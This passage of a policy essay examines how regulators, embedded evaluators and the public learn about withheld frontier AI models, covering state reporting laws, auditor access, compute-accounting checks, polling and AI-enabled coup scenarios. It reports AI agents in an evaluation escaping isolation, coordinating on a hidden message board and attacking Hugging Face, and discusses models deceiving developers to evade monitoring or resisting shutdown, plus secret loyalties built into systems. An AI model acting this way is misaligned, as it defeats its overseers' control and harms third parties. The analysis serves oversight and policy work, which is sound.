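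MONITOR and FRONTIER would both rely on independent verification organisations, which Third Way's *Check Before Launch* describes as a new kind of private auditor. Private auditors could probably hire technical staff faster than a government department could. But a company that chooses and pays its auditor has more influence over that auditor than over a government evaluator, so the rules on how auditors are chosen and paid would matter a lot.

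The White House may get auditors into companies sooner than Congress does. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House task force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Under the September accord, however, the auditors check the companies' controls, and the companies report to their own directors.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The nonprofit METR already has much closer access to Anthropic's models than SB 53 gives California. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees'. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. It gives other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

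Comparing METR's role at Anthropic to that of bank examiners overstates METR's authority. Examiners work for a government agency, a bank can't send them away, and lying to them is a crime. METR is inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. Several dozen organisations and individuals praised such voluntary steps in a September letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), but warned that these steps go only as far as the companies allow. They want independent audits to be compulsory.

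OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. At least one of the four has published unwelcome findings about the company. In October, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents.

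Four organisations will probably notice more than one would, especially since they have different skills. Apollo, for example, tests models for scheming, while Goodfire studies their internal workings. But an assessor with a defined task is less likely to come across something unexpected than one who can move around the company as staff do. If Larkfield asks Apollo to test one model for scheming, Apollo may never hear about a second model on another floor.

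Government testers also depend on invitations, and neither CAISI nor Britain's AI Security Institute can require a company to show it every model it has trained. CAISI often tests versions without the usual safeguards, which gives it serious access to each model, but outsiders can't tell from its tally of evaluations which models it tested or how many others the companies kept back. The British institute has published more, including its findings on Claude Mythos and on the weaknesses of Fable's filters.

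A company's right to redact an evaluator's report may matter more than any limit on the evaluator's access. The company can reasonably call an unannounced model a trade secret, and an evaluator bound by confidentiality terms may know about the model but be unable to tell anyone. Even when METR discloses that Anthropic has redacted a report, readers can't tell whether a redaction covers a training method or a new model.

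### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the outside world. The case shows how outsiders learn about unreleased models when something goes badly wrong.

| When outsiders learned | What they learned | Through whom |
|---|---|---|
| By July 23 | OpenAI's agents had hacked another company | Press reports |
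| August | About 1,200 agents had shared an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack | METR's investigation |
| September 4 | Other OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in May | Reuters |
| November 16 | California claimed that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards | The state's lawsuit |

A House bill unveiled after the OpenAI hack would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to a July 23 report (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). A month later, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pushing to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

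Outsiders learned much more from METR's investigation than from the first reports. METR concluded that the agents had mostly been trying to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers. An outsider who knew only about the intrusion might have suspected theft or sabotage and proposed the wrong remedy. But METR could hardly have counted the agents and studied their reasoning without OpenAI's cooperation, and it began its work after the harm had occurred.

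The German case is more worrying for oversight. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had known about the break-in for weeks without telling the public. It happened in May, so OpenAI itself seems not to have noticed for some time. No reporting duty can make a company disclose an incident it hasn't discovered. Even after OpenAI discovered this one, outsiders learned about it from journalists.

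State law might not have required OpenAI to report either incident. Under New York's law, as described in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a critical safety incident includes harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control that causes death or injury. California's definition is nearly the same. There are no reports that anyone was hurt in either break-in, and neither seems to have caused close to $1 billion in damage.

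The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It excludes deception during a test designed to provoke such behavior. OpenAI designed the July test to measure hacking, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply. But lawyers could argue over whether using a secret message board counts as deceiving OpenAI and how much it raised the risk of a catastrophe. The EU code may fit better, since it requires signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches at any stage of a model's life, even if they never release it.

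If the July break-in qualified as a reportable incident, OpenAI would have had 15 days to tell California. Such reports must also state whether the incident involved internal use, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The reports are confidential, so the state could have received one without the public knowing.

The Los Angeles Times reported on California's lawsuit in November, four months after the break-in. The suit may bring out internal documents, and if California wins, companies will have a financial reason to contain models during testing. It is much less useful for finding hidden models, because the state sued over an attack that was already public knowledge. Liability under the SAFE AI Act would have the same limit, because developers would pay for their models' unintended actions against other people only if someone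 noticed those actions and traced them to the developer.

### Finding a model the company hasn't mentioned

Suppose Larkfield trains a much stronger model, tells no outsiders, and the model causes no incidents. California receives a summary of any risk assessments Larkfield has made, but the summary needn't name the model. New York has the company's contact details. CAISI tests the models that Larkfield sends it. The MONITOR Act would add nothing until Larkfield applied to release the model. Under all of these arrangements, officials learn about the model only if Larkfield tells them or an employee takes the risk of doing so.

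An evaluator with the access METR has at Anthropic would have a good chance of finding the model, because someone who talks to staff every day and can see which models they use would probably notice that the best one isn't on any list. Larkfield could still restrict the project to a small team, and some AI companies do hide projects from their own employees. Even an evaluator who found the model might not be allowed to tell the government or the public.

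Of the three federal proposals, only the SAFE AI Act would both put officials inside Larkfield and require it to submit the model before staff used it. Hiding the model would then be a specific violation that an employee could report. Larkfield could still argue that its staff were only experimenting, so the act would need a much clearer definition of internal deployment than the state laws have.

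Inspectors could also check Larkfield's list of models against its use of computing power. Suppose its chips provide 100 units of computing in a quarter, and Larkfield reports that customers used 50, training the listed models took 20, and small experiments took 12. An inspector can then ask about the other 18. Larkfield might disguise a hidden training run as customer traffic, so the inspector would need the original records and the right to choose entries to examine closely. But training a frontier model takes so many chips for so long that it would be hard to hide in the accounts, and using the model heavily would take still more computing.

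Neither state's reporting rules give officials those records. Of today's arrangements, METR's presence inside Anthropic comes closest to allowing such a check, but it covers only one company and depends on that company's consent.

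## What the public and legislatures lose when only insiders know

Suppose an inspector checked Larkfield's computing records and found every model the company had trained. A few officials and evaluators would then know the true frontier, but confidentiality terms would probably stop them from telling anyone else. Voters and most legislators would still have to judge AI by what was public.

### Judging AI by the version at hand

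Most people use a free version of AI or none. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (2026) reported that OpenAI had more than 50 million paying subscribers among more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, or about one in 18. Only about 3% of American households were paying for AI in February 2026, according to Michigan Public (2026), though many people use paid versions at work or university. In June, Novak's *Just 16% of Americans Believe AI Will Positively Impact Society* (2026) described a Pew survey in which 51% of adults didn't use chatbots.

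There is little direct evidence that people underestimate AI because they use weak versions of it. No published experiment seems to have given one group a weaker model and another a stronger one, then asked both what the best AI can do. In a story carried by KRDO, Emily DeJeu, who teaches the business uses of AI at Carnegie Mellon University, called it "misguided" to judge AI's abilities by free services alone. That is sensible advice, but it doesn't show how people actually form their judgments.

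Surveys suggest that using AI teaches people little about it. For Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, researchers asked 5,154 adults in the summer of 2026 whether each of 12 statements about AI was accurate. The average score was 48%, roughly what guessing would produce. Daily users averaged 49%, although 82% of them said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults. The respondents weren't a random sample, but that wouldn't easily explain why daily users did no better than the rest.

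*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a Bryson Gillette survey published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, tested 2,000 adults on what AI could already do. Many knew that it could recommend films and translate. Just under half answered correctly about whether it could deceive people, and even fewer about whether it could act to avoid being shut down. Users can see that a chatbot translates well, but they are much less likely to see one resist shutdown. Outsiders know about that behaviour mainly because developers and evaluators have published tests. Secrecy may therefore limit public knowledge of dangerous abilities the most.

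People can also overrate the models they use. In a January 2025 survey of 500 people who had used language models, nearly half believed the models were smarter than themselves (The Decoder, *Nearly half of U.S. adults believe LLMs are smarter than they are*). In an experiment, *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people overestimate how much AI helps with simple tasks and underestimate how often they turn to it. Almost nobody said they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% used it when given the task. So using a weak model could raise or lower people's estimates of AI.

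Outsiders can't correct either mistake about a withheld model. A pollster can't even grade a quiz about the best existing AI without knowing what that AI can do.

### Letters, resignations and polls

A legislature with mistaken beliefs about unreleased models can pass a sensible law that takes effect too late. Most members of Congress can't tell whether those models are two months ahead of public ones or nine months ahead and already speeding up research, and the SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay is easier to defend in the first case.

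On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls. These insiders described their fears but not what any particular model could do, so the response to them is an imperfect guide to how people would respond to a published test score.

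Most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 71% said so in a May poll, and Pew found 63% in June. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that an AP-NORC poll found 64% in late September, after the letter and Coxon's resignation. The pollsters asked slightly different questions, so there could be a small change that these numbers don't show, but there is no sign of a large one.

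General attitudes toward AI had also become more negative before the letter. Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) compares five surveys that used random samples. In Pew's, from late June, 52% of people were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. In 2021 the ratio of concerned to excited had been about two to one. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* describes a May Gallup poll in which nearly 40% thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier.

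Fear of extinction from AI may be dividing Americans along political lines. In mid-September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026, but hardly changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. That comparison covers three years, too long to isolate the effect of Coxon's resignation, and other events close to the resignation could also have affected opinion. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and in September the leaders of several AI companies called for a slowdown themselves. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports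 that data centres had also become an issue in the midterm campaign. To separate the effects of these events, pollsters would have to ask the same people the same question before and after each one.

Two smaller studies suggest what might persuade people. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* found that reading an argument about AI risk left 65% of people's estimates of the danger unchanged, and the average rose by only about 1.3%. Concrete incidents may be more persuasive. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), which drew on focus groups of liberals and conservatives in July and August, identified a persuasive case for safety rules that cited the Hugging Face break-in as an example of emerging problems. Focus groups can show which messages people like, but not how many people changed their minds.

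In Congress, too, the break-in seems to have had the most influence. The House "kill switch" bill came after the break-in but was public five days before the staff letter. Representative Subramanyam's proposal on containing models also addressed what had gone wrong in the break-in. The letter's influence is harder to trace. The SAFE AI Act would let officials limit how fast capabilities grow, which resembles what the employees asked for, but its sponsors might have got the idea elsewhere. In September, Senator Chris Van Hollen called for mandatory safeguards and testing, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026).

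Voters had little opportunity to choose between the parties on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. AI also ranked low among voters' priorities before the letter. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll from around the start of June in which 27% of voters considered extinction from AI likely but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Democrats won the midterms in November, but these polls give little reason to think AI decided many votes.

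### Power that nobody else can see

The people who know about a withheld model could also use it against everyone else. In *AI-enabled coups*, the Forethought researchers Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that even dictators' power is limited today because they need soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government, and these people can refuse. AI that surpassed the best human experts at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons development could do much of their work.

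Suppose a plot needs 200 helpers and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is less than 2%. If AI does most of the work and the plotters need only five helpers, that chance rises to about 90%.

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. Leaders might make a workforce of AI systems loyal to themselves, someone might build a secret loyalty into a system that seems to serve everyone, or a few people might have exclusive access to the most dangerous abilities. Withholding a model can create exclusive access directly. It also makes a secret loyalty harder to find, because fewer people can examine the model.

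If three Larkfield executives had sole use of the sealed model, they could ask it to find weaknesses in a regulator's network, work out how to win over each member of a committee, and write contracts that made the army depend on Larkfield. To outsiders, this would look like ordinary lobbying and business. A regulator who knew how good the model was at hacking would search harder for intruders than one who thought Larkfield's best model was the one on sale. The executives could benefit without attempting a coup, as in Kokotajlo's example of leaders who use their AI to escape prosecution.

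Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of the work, lists leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters. Reports that go only from a company to the president would therefore inform some of the people who most need watching. Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share those systems with several groups. They want governments to increase oversight and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Each of these remedies depends on certain people having specific information.

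| Fact | Who needs to know | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model exists, and roughly how far it exceeds public models at hacking, persuasion, planning and weapons work | The public and legislators of every party | They can't guard against an advantage they don't know about |
| Who can use it, and who can remove its safeguards | The company's board, embedded evaluators and a legislative committee | Sole use by a few people is a warning sign |
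| What those people ask it to do | Inspectors who answer to neither the chief executive nor the president | Rules against misuse need someone who can detect a breach |
| How the company trained it, and whose orders it follows | Auditors with access to the weights and training data | A secret loyalty may never show in ordinary use |
| Which public bodies depend on it | Legislators, courts and the public | They can insist on a second supplier |

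The company or the government would have to publish only the first and last of these facts. Inspectors could check the rest in confidence.

Knowledge alone might not be enough, because a committee that knows Larkfield's executives have a far better hacking model than anyone else still can't defend itself without something comparable. Davidson and colleagues want to share access for this reason. But every extra user makes the model harder to secure. One way to limit that risk would be to let the committee's technical staff and a few independent agencies use the model inside the enclave, with records that the executives can't alter.

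The argument is a forecast about AI that surpasses human experts in several fields at once, and nobody has shown that a withheld model has been used in this way. Close competition also offers some protection, since a company two months ahead of its rivals has little time to exploit its lead. But Davidson and colleagues distinguish the danger of concentration within a leading project from that of concentration between projects, and competition does less to prevent the first. Larkfield's rivals might have an equally good model and still not know how three Larkfield executives were using their company's model.

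### Disclosure behind closed doors

Companies decide for themselves whether to share the public facts in the table, and by the best available measure they shared less in 2025 than in 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100, with one point for each kind of information they disclosed adequately. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. Companies revealed least about their training data, their computing power, how people used their models and the effects on society. They often published test results, but seldom with enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests.

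Some of the fall comes from changes to the index. The researchers revised the criteria in 2025 and added four companies, all of which scored in the bottom half. But companies also withdrew information. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Meta, whose score fell from 60 to 31, published no technical report for its Llama 4 model. AI21 Labs, one of the more open companies, stopped disclosing how much computing power and energy it used for training.

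The index also scores companies on their flagship models, so a company could earn a nearly perfect score while hiding a much stronger model. Publishing weights doesn't guarantee a high score. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three influential developers of open models, averaged 30.

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* draws on more than 150 documents to assess how 13 organisations report on their models' effects. The nonprofit warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure. California's and New York's confidential summaries are examples. The public now has more information than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. The leading organisations have made moderate progress on reporting incidents since 2025, and the rest have made only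 limited progress.

Private reports can still prevent harm, and officials may learn details that no company would publish. But the public can't tell whether anyone read a report or acted on it. Partnership on AI argues that private disclosure can't build trust by itself. Trust was already low in May, when 78% of Americans told CBS News (2026) that AI companies were trying to give themselves more power.

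### Alarm, hype and misdirected pressure

Telling everyone has drawbacks too. In September, 73% of Americans said they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A frightening test result could add to that fear without giving people anything useful to do about it.

Better information might not calm the public. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 79% of those who knew most about AI's current abilities thought possible extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who knew least. The best-informed were also more supportive of strong regulation, while the least-informed were more willing to let technology companies decide. This doesn't prove that knowledge caused the difference, but it is evidence against the idea that public concern is mostly ignorance. Concern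 also doesn't always lead to extreme demands. The headline finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) was that Americans wanted to slow AI development, not stop it.

Developers can also profit from alarm, since a model that sounds dangerous also sounds valuable. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) portrays the public as accepting AI leaders' claims that their technology could destroy humanity. People who sell AI do sometimes exaggerate. According to KRDO's story, researchers accused the entrepreneur Matt Shumer of overstating his model's performance in 2024, for which he apologised. The risk of hype is a good reason to distrust a company's announcement about a model nobody else can test, but a weaker reason to distrust scores that an independent evaluator has confirmed. Secrecy doesn't prevent hype either, because a company can still hint at what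 its model can do and leave outsiders to imagine the rest.

The most practical objection is that public pressure may be misdirected. About two-thirds of Americans oppose building new data centres, according to Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026). They may have good local reasons, such as electricity prices, but blocking a new data centre wouldn't reveal what models a company already has or stop its staff from using them. It could even lead a company short of chips to serve fewer customers and keep more computing power for itself.

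People may be choosing that target partly because they can see it. They also support rules aimed at the models themselves. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a majority preferred binding oversight to the alternatives, and 86% supported a guaranteed off switch. The institute campaigns for such rules, so its wording may have increased the support it reported. But to write rules that cover withheld models, legislators would need to know roughly what those models can do.
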